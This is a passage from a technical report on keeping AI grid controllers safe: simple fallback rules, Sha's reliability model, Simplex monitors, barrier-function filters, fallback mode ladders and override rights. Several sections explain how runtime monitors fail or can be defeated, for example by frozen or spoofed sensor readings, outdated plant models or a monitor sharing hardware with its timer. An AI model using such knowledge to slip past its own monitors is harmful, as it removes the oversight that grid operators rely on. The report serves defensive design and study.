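
| | Droop control on 50 units | Central AI dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Each unit's own speed | Frequency, the output and spare capacity of 50 units, line flows, breaker positions |
| Links | None | A working link from every unit and back again |
| Computation | A subtraction and a multiplication | An estimate of the state of the grid, then a trained model's output for 50 units |
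| Human judgement | None at the time | None in closed-loop use, approval in advisory use |
| Effect of one failure | One unit does not respond | A failure at the centre can affect all 50 |

The dispatcher would also be slower. If the invented grid lost 500 MW at once, its frequency would fall by 0.625 Hz every second. If the dispatcher took two seconds to gather data, compute and send commands, the frequency would drop to 48.75 Hz before any turbine began to move, and the turbines would then need as long to respond as they do under droop control. But the dispatcher could avoid overloading a line, whereas a governor has no information about line loads. That advantage matters more in the minutes after the governors have stopped the fall in frequency.

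The rule remains in use as AI enters control rooms. PJM (2019), which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, calls this fast response the first line of defence. The Texas grid operator is promoting AI as an aid to its staff, but the regional standard that Texas RE posted in May 2026 still sets droop and deadband parameters for governors.

### Verification and Sha's model

Engineers can check simple logic more completely than complex logic. A digital controller with 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, far more than any test could cover. A relay with one threshold and a timer has so few that engineers can test nearly all of its behaviour. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) makes the same point about drones, describing a backup controller with limited performance that is simple enough to test exhaustively.

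Lui Sha, a computer scientist, gave this argument a mathematical form in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), which relates the reliability of software to its complexity and to the resources available for developing it. University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides based on Sha's own, sets out three postulates. Other things being equal, more complex software is harder to make reliable. The last few bugs are much harder to find than the first. And every project has a finite budget. The model that fits them is

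R(E, C, t) = e^(−kCt/E)

where R is the chance that the software runs for a time t without failing, C is its complexity, E is the effort spent on it and k is a constant. Doubling the complexity doubles the failure rate, and doubling the effort halves it. The returns on effort diminish. If kCt equals 1, then one, two, four and eight units of effort give reliabilities of about 37, 61, 78 and 88 percent.

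The finite budget matters most when a team considers writing several versions of a program and combining their outputs by vote, because each version then gets only a share of the effort. In an exercise in the University of Illinois slides, a component has a mean time to failure of 10 years, and students compare ways of backing it up. The figures below follow from the formula. The last row extends the exercise to a simple backup built within the original budget.

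| Design | Still working after 1 year | Still working after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| One complex version | 90.5% | 22.3% |
| Three complex versions that vote, full effort on each | 97.5% | 12.7% |
| Three complex versions that vote, one budget split three ways | 83.3% | 0.04% |
| One complex version and a backup a tenth as complex, full effort on each | 99.9% | 89.2% |
| The same pair, one budget split equally | 99.6% | 75.4% |

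Voting does badly over 15 years because two of the three versions have to survive, and by then each has probably failed. The simple backup does well because its failure rate is very low, even with half the budget. The table also overstates the reliability of the voting designs by assuming that the versions fail independently. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) reports that John Knight and Nancy Leveson discredited this assumption with an experiment in 1986. It also reports that Sha almost always favoured one good version over three, even assuming uncorrelated faults.

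The Safety-Critical Systems Club has collected two incidents that fit the pattern. In one, a hidden software fault shut down a primary flight-handling system and then its backup, which ran identical software. The outage affected up to 1,900 flights. In the other, every computer on a military aircraft failed and restarted as it passed through the speed of sound. Its momentum and mechanical controls kept it flying, and the pilot didn't notice. In a 2020 paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, Leveson similarly credits simple mechanical devices in nuclear weapons with extremely high assurance against accidental detonation. However, those devices only have to prevent a detonation, whereas a grid has to keep running.

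The postulates are less well supported than the algebra. Wassyng and Maibaum (2012) report only anecdotal evidence that complex problems lead to undependable systems, but an enormous amount of evidence that complex programs are hard to maintain. *Stabilization Without Simplification* (2026) shows mathematically that the effort needed to change software can become more predictable even while the average effort stays the same or grows. Mature software may therefore be complex yet rarely surprise its maintainers, but the result is about the effort of making changes and does not give a failure rate.

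The Surfing Complexity blog post *Dijkstra never took a biology course* (2025) disputes the first postulate, arguing that real systems become more reliable when engineers add reliability features, which also make the systems more complex. This is true of Sha's own remedy, since a controller with a backup has more parts than a controller alone. The two positions are compatible if only the function that has to survive must be simple and the rest of the system may be complex.

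Language models also challenge the assumption of a finite budget. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to produce many versions of a program now that these models have made writing code much cheaper. But E in the formula includes the work of finding the last faults, which cheaper coding doesn't necessarily reduce, and versions from one language model may well share their mistakes.

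For a learned controller, it is unclear what C should measure. The code that runs a neural network may be only a few hundred lines long, but the network's behaviour depends on millions of trained parameters. Sha's model gives a good reason to keep the fallback simple, but nobody can use it to calculate how reliable the learned controller is.

### Rare emergencies, missing signals and little time

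Ten years of hourly grid records contain 87,600 hours. If the grid spends one hour a year in an emergency, only ten of those hours contain the data a learned controller most needs, and all ten may have different causes. Many models could fit the other 87,590 hours equally well and still behave differently in the ten emergency hours. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this non-uniqueness in *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* and point out that nearly equivalent models may respond differently to the same disturbance. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments on grids.

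Engineers can simulate as many emergencies as they like, but only of the kinds they think to include. Still, the rarity of real emergencies is an argument against learning, not against complexity. A program that computes its response from the grid's physical equations may be extremely complicated but need no data from past emergencies.

Lost signals are a problem for that program too. Suppose that during a storm each reading has a 99 percent chance of reaching the control centre, independently of the others. A controller that needs 100 readings would have all of them only 37 percent of the time. Good central software estimates missing readings, so it would fail less often than this figure implies. But in a real emergency, many readings tend to be lost at once, because a power cut also disables communication equipment. A governor that measures the speed of its own shaft has no second reading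 to check against, but if its sensor fails, only one unit out of fifty responds wrongly.

Emergencies leave operators little time to judge an action. In the hydroelectric example, the frequency could reach 47.5 Hz in fourteen seconds, too fast for anyone to approve any action, simple or complex. The operator's understanding matters in slower emergencies, such as when a line will overheat in ten minutes. Suppose an AI recommends opening a second line, cutting output at one plant and raising it at three others. Opening a line on an overloaded grid can sometimes divert power usefully, but it looks like a mistake, and the operator would need to run a new simulation to find out whether it would help. A recommendation to cut one plant by 100 MW is much easier to check. The operator therefore needs an action whose effects are easy to confirm, which a long computation can produce as well as a short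 one.

### Points of attack

An intruder who takes over a central dispatcher can misdirect every unit it controls, but would have to reach fifty machines to misdirect fifty isolated governors. Craig Rieger, a control engineer formerly at Idaho National Laboratory, applies this reasoning to whole regions in an article for the Dakota Digital Academy. His model is the chemical plant, which engineers divide into units so that only a few physical quantities, such as a flow, link one unit to the next. He argues that if grid regions shared as few cyber, control and power dependencies as possible, each could stay stable and keep a failure from spreading. He offers this as a design principle, without test results.

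Complex software also gives intruders more to exploit. Tests confirm how a program handles the inputs its developers foresaw, but *Leveraging Complexity in Software for Cybersecurity* observes that unforeseen inputs will almost certainly make it behave in other ways, and that some of these behaviours will be vulnerabilities. The same paper, however, supports running many different complex versions of a program. This matters for the fifty governors, because a single flaw could expose all of them if they have the same firmware.

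Some attacks need no access to the grid's controls. *Protecting the Grid against IoT Botnets of High-Wattage Devices* (2018) studies attackers who control many high-wattage, internet-connected appliances. If they switch the appliances on together, demand jumps and the frequency falls. Governors respond as they would to the loss of a power station, but only until they have used up the spinning reserve, the extra power that running generators can provide. Fixed rules are also predictable, so an attacker who knows the load-shedding thresholds can estimate how many appliances it would take to reach them.

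### Emergencies that nobody foresaw

A fixed rule reflects what its designers expected. When something else happens, the rule may do nothing or make matters worse. Droop control does not help against excessive voltage, and in Spain in April 2025 many plants were running on fixed settings that did not adjust as the voltage rose. Expectations also go out of date. *iDroop* (2016) notes that droop control relies on demand falling a little when the frequency falls, and that electronic loads are making demand less sensitive to frequency.

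Strengthening the response from a simple control rule doesn't always make a grid safer. *Locational Aspect of Fast Frequency Reserves in Low-Inertia Systems* (2022) simulated a grid in which inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries, supplied 80 percent of the fast response from one location. A very strong response amplified disturbances, and an even stronger one would have made the grid unstable. Each device still followed a simple rule, but choosing a safe setting for it required studying the whole grid.

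A good emergency rule responds to an effect and doesn't need to identify the cause. The engineers who first installed governors did not foresee a botnet of air conditioners or a learned controller with a frozen input, but governors respond to both because both upset the balance of supply and demand. A few rules based on frequency, voltage and line current can therefore deal with many causes that nobody listed. They fail when a danger doesn't show up in any of these quantities, or when two dangers require opposite actions. A learned controller might do better in such cases, but its designers can't assume that it will, because it was also trained on emergencies that someone had listed.

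Work on finite automata, which are very simple model machines, offers a rough parallel for the cases left over. *Remembering Chandra Kintala* (2010) reports that a machine that is right on nearly all inputs can be smaller than one that is always right, and that no function limits how much smaller it can be. By analogy, a small rule may cover most emergencies, while a rule that also covers every exception could be too large for anyone to verify. The exceptions are better left to people and slower software, provided the small rule keeps the grid running long enough for them to act.

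### Optimised action that would save more customers

If the grid is 200 MW short and the relays disconnect blocks of customers using 300 MW, customers using 100 MW lose power unnecessarily. An optimiser could disconnect exactly 200 MW, keep the waterworks supplied and avoid overloading a line. Learned controllers have outperformed fixed load-shedding rules in simulation, so there is some evidence for this objection to simple rules.

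Whether the optimiser is better than the relays depends on how often it fails and how much demand is lost when it does. If the relays always work and an optimiser failure blacks out all 5,000 MW of demand, the optimiser's expected loss is 200(1 − q) + 5,000q MW, where q is its chance of failure. This is below the relays' 300 MW only if q is less than about one in 48. To demonstrate such a rate with 95 percent confidence, testers would need about 140 realistic emergencies without a failure. The relays can fail too. If they caused a total blackout once in 100 emergencies, the optimiser would break even at about one failure in 33.

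This comparison assumes that only one of the two can be used. If the optimiser acts first and the relays stay armed behind it, the grid loses 300 MW instead of 5,000 MW when the optimiser fails. The combination performs better than the relays alone at any failure rate, as long as a failing optimiser does no damage of its own and leaves the relays enough time to act. The optimiser can propose actions, but it must not be able to disarm a relay or change its threshold.

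Operators can also optimise in advance. Every five minutes, a central program could work out which customers each relay should disconnect and store the list in the relay. In an emergency, the relay would need only its frequency reading and the list. If its link to the program had failed, the relay would use an older list, which might be less fair or less efficient but would still reduce demand. *Decentralized Primary Frequency Control in Power Networks* (2014) goes further by using optimisation to design the control rule itself. It derives the responses of generators and loads from one optimisation problem, and each device then acts on the local frequency and its own costs.

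A better local rule may be worth some extra computation. *Dynamic Droop Control in Low-inertia Power Systems* (2019) found that ordinary droop control can't improve the frequency's behaviour during a disturbance without requiring more sustained effort from the devices that provide the control. Virtual inertia, in which electronics imitate a heavy rotating machine, made the frequency vary widely when measurements were noisy. A modified droop rule could keep the frequency from dipping below its final value without changing the sustained effort. It is more mathematically complex but still needs no outside communication.

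Simple checks can also make complex proposals safer, within limits. Sha's example uses Bubblesort, a slow but simple sorting method, to check the output of Quicksort, which is faster but more intricate. The check is quick because Bubblesort does little work on a list that is already in order. But as *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* points out, the check would not detect that Quicksort had deleted or altered entries. Similarly, checking that a load-shedding plan adds up to 200 MW would not reveal that the plan cuts power to a hospital.

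### Complexity in the choice and timing of modes

Deciding when to enter an emergency mode can be complex even if the mode itself is simple. In the Simplex architecture, a switch transfers control from an unverified controller to a simple, verified one. The switch has to distinguish safe states from unsafe ones, which *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the key challenge of the design. If it acts too late, the simple controller can't save the grid, and if it acts too early, operators lose the better performance of the unverified controller. Switching can itself do harm, as *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) warns with the example of pacemakers, where small changes in control matter.

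In the Illinois exercise, the 89.2 percent figure for a complex controller with a simple backup depends on a perfect switch. If the switch has a 90 percent chance of working when needed, the figure drops to 82 percent. If the switch is as complex as the main controller and just as likely to have failed after 15 years, it drops to 37 percent, and most of the backup's benefit is lost. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) therefore limits the guarantee to cases where both the simple controller and the decision module execute correctly.

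This objection succeeds against designs that treat the fallback as simple and ignore the switch, so the switch's measurements, links and computations must count among the emergency dependencies. It is much weaker against controls that are always on and so need no switch. Governors follow their droop rule at all times, whatever the central dispatcher orders. Load-shedding relays are always armed and only check whether the frequency has crossed a threshold. Where a few permanent rules can do the job, engineers should prefer them to a separate emergency mode.

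### The control rule and the operator's task

A simple control can leave people with a hard job. The Illinois slides use power steering as an example of a simple backup, because a mechanical linkage lets the driver steer when the power assistance fails, though the driver has to push harder. A control can also stay complicated so that people have little to do. In 2012, Boeing's chief pilot for new aircraft told the Flight Safety Foundation that after a double engine failure on the 787, the autopilot stays engaged on emergency power and the crew's first task is to select two modes.

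Suppose a learned dispatcher that sets the output of fifty power plants on a grid stops working. The governors will steady the frequency, but staff must choose an output for each plant and tell its operators. At two minutes a call, two people would need 50 minutes to phone every plant. A slightly more elaborate fallback could keep each plant on its last agreed schedule and divide any shortfall among the plants in fixed shares, so staff would have to decide only the total. This requires a link to each plant and some extra arithmetic. If the links are also down, the governors still work, and staff can phone the largest plants first.

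## Engineering designs: handing control from an AI to a simpler controller

A fallback controller helps only if it takes over in time. Control engineers have several ways to time the handover. They can prove that some of these keep the system within its limits, but each proof depends on conditions that may not hold in a real grid.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, whose reliability model favours a simple backup, developed the best-known design with colleagues. It was about 20 years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) described it. The Simplex architecture has four parts:

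- The learned controller, which nobody has verified, proposes an action at every check.
- The fallback controller, which engineers have verified in advance, computes its own action continuously.
- The switching monitor, which engineers also verify, decides which action reaches the equipment.
- The recoverable region is the set of states from which the fallback controller can still keep the system within its safe limits.

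The monitor passes the learned controller's action only if every state it could lead to before the next check lies in the recoverable region. Otherwise, the monitor applies the fallback controller's action. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system for a solar plant. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning controls the plant's voltage, and the fallback is a droop controller.

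The recoverable region is smaller than the set of states within the limits. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no brake can stop it in time.

The invented grid with the frozen measurement behaves the same way. The hydro plant cuts its output by 20 MW per second, and the frequency falls faster and faster. Suppose the fallback can raise output at the same 20 MW per second, and nothing else responds. The frequency then keeps falling until the plant is back at 600 MW. To keep it from dropping below 49 Hz, the fallback has to take over within about 6.3 seconds, when the frequency is still 49.5 Hz. Without a takeover, the grid stays above the 49 Hz limit for almost three more seconds, but by then this fallback is too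 late to keep it there.

The example also shows that a Simplex monitor allows bad commands as long as the fallback could still recover. Here, it would let the plant keep cutting output for several seconds. A grid company that wants the frequency to stay closer to 50 Hz has to set a tighter limit.

### Why the rule keeps the system safe

The proof is by induction, showing that a system in the recoverable region at one check is still there at the next. If the monitor passes the AI's action, the rule ensures that every state up to and including the next check is in the region. If the monitor rejects the action, the fallback takes over from a state inside the region and keeps the system within its limits from then on. Every later state is therefore also one from which the fallback can keep the system within its limits, so it is in the region too. The same argument applies at each later check,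 so a system that starts in the region never leaves it, and never breaks a limit, because no state in the region does.

The argument does not depend on any property of the learned controller, so it holds even if the controller is badly trained or an intruder has taken it over. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a supplier can change the controller without anyone repeating the proof. They add that a monitor does not remove the need for some confidence in the controller itself.

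The argument does need all of these assumptions:

- The system starts in the recoverable region.
- Measurements are correct to within a stated error.
- The model of the plant correctly bounds how far the state can move between checks.
- The monitor finishes every check on time, and the switch works.
- The fallback controller and the equipment respond as the engineers calculated.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. Everything else on the list needs its own protection.

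Engineers may not have a fallback they can verify in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) instead use checks while the system runs, and prove that this is safe too. In designs of this kind, as Hobbs and colleagues explain, the backup keeps proposing complete recovery plans and the monitor checks them. If a new plan fails the check, the system follows the last one that passed. Every plan has to end in a state the system can stay in indefinitely, such as a holding circle for an aircraft. For a grid, that state would be a steady frequency with no overloaded lines and some power in reserve. A stored grid plan would go out of date as soon as a line tripped.

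### A water tank

In a simple example, the level in a tank must not rise above 10 m. While the pump runs, the level can rise 0.3 m a minute. The fallback is to stop the pump, which takes one minute, so the level can rise another 0.3 m after the order. The recoverable region therefore ends at 9.7 m when the pump is running.

The monitor checks the level every five minutes. Under AI control, the level can rise 1.5 m between checks, and it must be no higher than 9.7 m at the next check. The AI may therefore keep control only while the true level is at most 9.7 − 1.5 = 8.2 m. If the level sensor can be wrong by 0.2 m, a reading of 8.0 m may mean a true level of 8.2 m, so the monitor's threshold must be 8.0 m.

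| Time between checks | Possible rise before the next check | Possible rise while the pump stops | Highest level for AI control | With a sensor error of 0.2 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1.5 m | 0.3 m | 8.2 m | 8.0 m |
| 1 minute | 0.3 m | 0.3 m | 9.4 m | 9.2 m |

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the general form of this calculation. The designer shrinks the recoverable region by a margin based on how fast the system can change and the time between checks.

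An engineer who is unsure about the pump and cautiously assumes 0.4 m a minute has to take control from the AI at 7.6 m, which gives up 0.6 m of usable storage. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this loss in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. They use several fallback controllers instead of one, calculate in advance where each can recover under various conditions, and have the monitor assemble the recoverable region for the current conditions. They tested the idea on a wheeled robot that follows a path. A grid could benefit similarly, since its recoverable region depends on which lines and plants are in service.

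### Filters that alter single actions

Simplex replaces the AI's action completely. A safety filter changes it as little as possible. The usual method needs a barrier function h(x), where x is the state of the system. The function is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter also needs a model of how the state changes:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

Here u is the action, f(x) is the change that happens without any action, and g(x) is the effect of the action. The control-barrier condition, as Hobbs and colleagues give it, is

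L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The total rate of change of h is L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u, where the first term is the rate without any action and the second is what the action adds. The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero. The condition therefore lets h fall quickly when the system is far from the boundary, more slowly as it gets nearer, and not at all on the boundary. Among the actions that satisfy the condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the AI's proposal.

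For the tank, h can be 10 minus the level in metres, and α can be 0.1 × h per minute. The level may then rise by at most 0.1 × (10 − level) metres a minute. With a variable-speed pump that responds at once, the AI can fill the tank at the full 0.3 m a minute up to 7 m. The filter slows the pump to 0.2 m a minute at 8 m and 0.1 m a minute at 9 m. It has to repeat the calculation often, because if it allowed 0.2 m a minute at 8 m and did not recalculate for 15 minutes, the level would reach 11 m. A pump that responds slowly needs a barrier function that includes the pump's speed as well as the level.

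Damare and colleagues use a barrier function, h, to decide when to switch. Their monitor predicts h one control period ahead under the neural network's proposed action and subtracts the largest possible prediction error. It switches to the droop controller if the result is zero or less, or if the system could leave its operating range before the next check. Because this test depends on the proposed action, it can be less strict than the tank's threshold. For example, a command to stop the pump is harmless at 9 m, so a monitor that checked the command could allow it.

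A filter may find no action that satisfies all its conditions, because equipment has limits and conditions can conflict. For example, a falling frequency can require more output from a plant while an overloaded line requires less. Jäger and colleagues warn that filters are short-sighted and can lead a system into such a state. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller for this case, so a grid company with a filter would still need a fallback.

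The two groups disagree about which design causes rapid, jerky changes that wear out equipment. Hobbs and colleagues associate these changes with switching and describe filter output as smooth. Jäger and colleagues attribute them to filters, arguing that small fluctuations near the boundary can repeatedly turn a condition on and off. They take this criticism from earlier work and use it to argue for their own Simplex design. Both mechanisms are plausible, so a grid company should test for wear on its own equipment.

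A compromise is to blend the two controllers' commands, giving the fallback more weight as the system approaches a limit. Blending makes the commands smoother, but the two controllers may cancel each other out. If the AI commands 100 MW more and the fallback commands 100 MW less, equal weights produce no change, which may be worse than following either one. Blending and filtering also make sense only for quantities that can vary gradually, such as a plant's output, and not for a breaker, which is either open or closed.

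### How late a monitor can wait

Engineers call Simplex, safety filters and similar designs "runtime assurance" because the checking happens while the system runs. One such system, on American F-16 fighters, predicts collisions with the ground. Its only manoeuvre is to roll the wings level and pull up. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

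The case shows that an automatic handover to one simple manoeuvre can work in seconds outside a laboratory. It is not evidence about learned controllers, because the system overruled a person.

Hobbs and colleagues report that the F-16 system's requirements put "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second, and preventing collisions last. The order makes sense because pilots can turn the system off. During development, one pilot predicted that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to do so. The designers therefore asked test pilots to dive towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. They concluded from the results that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Control-room staff might also disable a monitor that kept taking control of plants from the AI for no visible reason.

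One of the F-16 rules would be dangerous on a grid. The F-16 system does not act if a subsystem it relies on has failed, which leaves the pilot in control. If a grid's monitor stopped acting when its sensor failed, a closed-loop AI would keep running without supervision, so losing the monitor must itself end closed-loop control.

Hobbs and colleagues also advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller can do the whole job. A monitor adds cost, parts that can fail and points of attack, so the AI has to be useful enough to justify the monitor.

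### A ladder of modes for a grid controller

The F-16 has one fallback manoeuvre, whereas a grid can give up functions in several steps. The ladder below illustrates this with invented thresholds.

| Mode | Trigger for entering it | Information needed | Who has authority | Condition for moving back up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in closed loop | Approval by the shift manager in the normal state | Plant outputs, line flows, breaker positions, forecasts, a working monitor | The AI, within fixed limits; any operator may stop it | Already the top mode |
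| AI as adviser | The monitor overrules the AI three times in an hour, or the inputs are unlike the training data | The same, plus enough time to check each proposal | Control-room operator | Engineers have found the fault, and the AI's advice has passed every check for 24 hours |
| Fixed-rule dispatch | The grid loses its N-1 margin, the monitor fails, or the AI stops | The total shortfall, agreed schedules, a link to each plant | Operator sets the total; fixed shares divide it among plants | N-1 margin restored for an hour, and measurements agree with separate instruments |
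| Local control | Links to the plants fail, or central measurements contradict each other | Each machine's own speed and voltage | Governors and staff at each plant | Links work for 30 minutes, and the control centre has confirmed each plant's output |
| Load shedding or islanding | Frequency falls past a fixed threshold, or an operator orders it | Frequency at each relay; for islanding, also the local balance of supply and demand | Relays; operators for manual disconnection | Frequency is steady, and there is enough spare generation for each block before it reconnects |

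Lower modes can generally recover from more states, because they rely on fewer systems or are allowed to cut more service. If the grid loses 800 MW and has only 600 MW of reserve, no dispatch rule can supply everyone, but relays can still keep the grid running by disconnecting 200 MW of demand. The Simplex rule therefore extends to the whole ladder, so that a grid may stay in one mode only while a lower mode could still rescue it.

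The grid can skip modes when it falls back to simpler control, and a fast fall in frequency triggers the relays directly from any mode. Advisory mode, in which operators examine each of the AI's proposals, is suitable when the AI's reliability is in doubt but the grid is operating normally. If the grid is not operating normally, operators have too little time to examine each proposal, so control should go straight to fixed-rule dispatch.

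Designers should also check that no fallback mode depends on something whose loss triggers it. Fixed-rule dispatch needs a communications link to each plant, so it can't be the response to a communications failure.

### Handing control back

Suppose the tank's AI loses control to the fallback when the water reaches 8.2 m and regains it as soon as the level drops below that. The AI fills the tank, the fallback stops the pump, customers draw the level down, and the AI starts the pump again. This cycle can repeat for hours and wear out the pump. On a grid, each change of controller can also change the output of several plants, and the resulting disturbance may trigger the next change.

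A simple remedy is hysteresis, which means setting the return threshold well away from the exit threshold. If the AI regains control only at 7 m, and customers draw 0.1 m a minute, the return comes 12 minutes later than it would at 8.2 m. Damare and colleagues return control to the neural network only if

h(x) ≥ m × η × |dh/dt|

where η is the control period and m is a number greater than one. With m = 5, the safety margin must be at least as large as the amount it would lose in five periods at its current rate of change. The system must also be well inside its operating range. The rule is only a heuristic, and the safety proof doesn't depend on it, because the monitor can always take control away again.

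Another remedy is to keep the simpler controller in charge for a minimum time, so that a disturbance can die down before the AI resumes control. The switch from the AI to the simpler controller must have no such delay, because the grid might leave the recoverable region during the wait.

The transfer should be smooth. If the AI is running a plant at 350 MW and the fallback's schedule sets 500 MW, an immediate jump would add a 150 MW disturbance, so the fallback should start at 350 MW and move gradually. It has to start from the plant's measured output, not from the AI's last command. In the frozen-measurement example, the plant is still producing 560 MW two seconds after the order to drop to 100 MW. A fallback that started from 100 MW would carry out the AI's mistaken order. Engineers must also include the time for a gradual transfer when they calculate the recoverable region.

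Returning control to the AI should be harder than taking it away, because the AI may still have the fault that caused the exit. An unnecessary exit only makes the grid run less efficiently for a while. Damare and colleagues' return rule depends only on the state of the microgrid, so the neural network can regain control with its fault intact. Their proof still holds, but only if the monitor works every time. If a monitor fails once in 1,000 demands and a faulty AI requires it to step in ten times a day, it will fail to stop the AI about once every 100 days.

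In the traditional design, the fallback keeps control permanently once it has taken over, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). This prevents repeated failures, but a single false alarm ends the AI's use. Phan and colleagues instead retrain the neural network while the fallback is in control, then give control back to it. For a grid, it would be safer if the retrained network only gave advice at first, because its earlier test results may no longer apply.

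### Two published fallback plans

*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI with more autonomy needs more structure around it. It assigns every warning signal a threshold, an action and a person or system with authority to act. The signals include the remaining safety margin, the number of times the AI's actions run into a constraint, and near misses. If a signal crosses a hard threshold, the system narrows the AI's range of actions. If the breaches persist, it switches to a conservative policy, and if the risk stays high, a person must authorise each action before it takes effect. For power grids, the paper proposes conservative redispatch first, then automatic protection, and finally controlled load shedding.

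Counting how often the AI runs into a constraint is a useful addition to Simplex, because it can show that the controller is deteriorating long before the grid nears a limit. The last step, human authorisation, is weaker because it suits a supply chain, where trouble develops over days, better than a grid. The paper is conceptual and gives no thresholds or test results for grids.

Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, is more specific about who may stop an AI and for how long. He wants residents and public bodies, as well as operators, to be able to stop AI systems that control electricity, buildings and traffic signals.

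| Who may pause the AI | Grounds | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|
| Duty engineers | Immediate risk to safety or to the system's integrity | 4 hours |
| A designated municipal controller | Measures of equity, accessibility or service quality cross agreed thresholds | 72 hours |
| A civic board with community members | Material, persistent or systemic harm | 30 days |

His example thresholds include a predicted hazard rate of one in 10,000 per hour and a disparity ratio of 1.2. The ratio compares the share of its electricity that a protected group loses with the share everyone else loses. The fallback for power removes machine learning from dispatch and follows a fixed list of contingencies under the N-1 rule. If supply falls short, it rotates power cuts among districts, limits the disparity between groups and exempts clinics and lifts.

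Mushkani simulated one day with a shortage and two groups of customers, including a protected group with medical or accessibility needs. The simulation held total unserved energy at 76.5 MWh with and without the override. With the override, the protected group's share fell from 49.7 to 14.2 MWh, and the disparity ratio fell from 5.61 to 0.69. The data were synthetic, and the original controller's cost formula put the protected group at a disadvantage. The simulation shows that the fallback can share out a shortage more fairly, but it did not test whether the fallback keeps a grid stable.

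He also offers a proof that if the fallback respects the disparity cap in every interval, it respects the cap over the whole period. This isn't true in general. Suppose the protected group needs 90 MWh in the first hour and the others need 10, and each group loses half. In the second hour the protected group needs 10 MWh and the others need 90, and each group loses a tenth. The ratio is exactly 1 in both hours, but over the two hours the protected group loses 46 percent of its electricity and the others lose 14 percent, a ratio of 3.3. The claim holds if the groups' shares of demand stay constant. Otherwise, the fallback has to track running totals for each group.

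The time limits prevent a temporary pause from becoming permanent without review, but the end of a four-hour pause doesn't mean the fault has gone. A grid company that adopted these limits should also set conditions for the state of the grid and the state of the AI, and keep the fallback in control until both sets of conditions are met.

### What the proofs leave out

**False measurements.** The tank's threshold allows for an error of 0.2 m, which doesn't cover a gauge that freezes. If the gauge sticks at 7 m, the monitor approves the AI's actions at every check, and the tank overflows after ten minutes. Hobbs and colleagues describe a separate failure monitor that checks for stale or missing signals. It could detect that the pump has run for five minutes without the reading changing. An intruder could defeat this check by feeding in false readings that rise and fall plausibly, so the tank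 also needs an independent gauge.

A monitor can hand over control too late if its model of the plant is wrong. Suppose a contractor fits a larger pump that raises the level by 0.5 m a minute, and nobody updates the monitor. At 8.2 m the monitor leaves the AI in control, and five minutes later the level would be 10.7 m. The correct threshold for the new pump is 7 m. Engineers can allow for uncertainty by requiring the safety condition to hold for every disturbance within a stated range, but the guarantee then holds only within that range.

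The modelling problem is worse for larger systems. Damare and colleagues derived barrier functions for microgrids with up to three energy sources, and Hobbs and colleagues say that methods for calculating such regions in advance generally do not scale to complex systems. For a national grid, engineers would have to simplify the model or simulate the recovery again at every check, and longer simulations are more sensitive to errors. They could also divide the grid into parts. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* gives each part a contract, which guarantees its behaviour as long as the other parts meet certain assumptions. If one part breaks its contract, its neighbours' guarantees may fail too.

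**A faulty monitor.** Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?" A second monitor would need a third, and so on. Supporters of Simplex answer by keeping the switching logic simple enough to verify. The monitor's timing matters as much as its logic. The decision module that Jäger and colleagues built took 0.028 milliseconds on average but 4.13 at worst, and a designer has to plan for the worst case. A separate timer can help if it switches to the fallback whenever the monitor fails to send its regular signal. It offers less protection if it runs on the same computer as the monitor, because a single fault could disable both (a common-cause failure).

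**States from which no safe action exists.** An earthquake or several simultaneous faults can put a grid outside every recoverable region. The induction then has no safe state to start from, and the filter has no permitted action to select. Designers still have to decide beforehand what the equipment should do. Hobbs and colleagues note that steering back towards the safe set is not necessarily the best response, and mention a method that minimises damage when a collision is inevitable. The equivalent for a grid is to disconnect generators before they are damaged and preserve the plants that can start without outside power, so that engineers can restore supply sooner.

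## Simulation experiments with AI grid controllers

Methods for proving that a safeguard works do not generally scale to a national grid, so researchers test AI controllers on simulated grids. A blackout there harms nobody, and they can repeat the same fault with and without a safeguard. They measure a test grid's size in buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. Most test grids are small, and the largest described below has 140 buses.

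### The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

In 2019, the French grid operator RTE and its partners launched a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. Each competitor's program ran a simulated grid in five-minute steps. It could cheaply rearrange the connections between lines or, at greater cost, change what power stations produce. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) reports that reinforcement learning did best in the first round, which ended with ten secret test scenarios. That round's grid had only 14 buses and 20 lines, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022).

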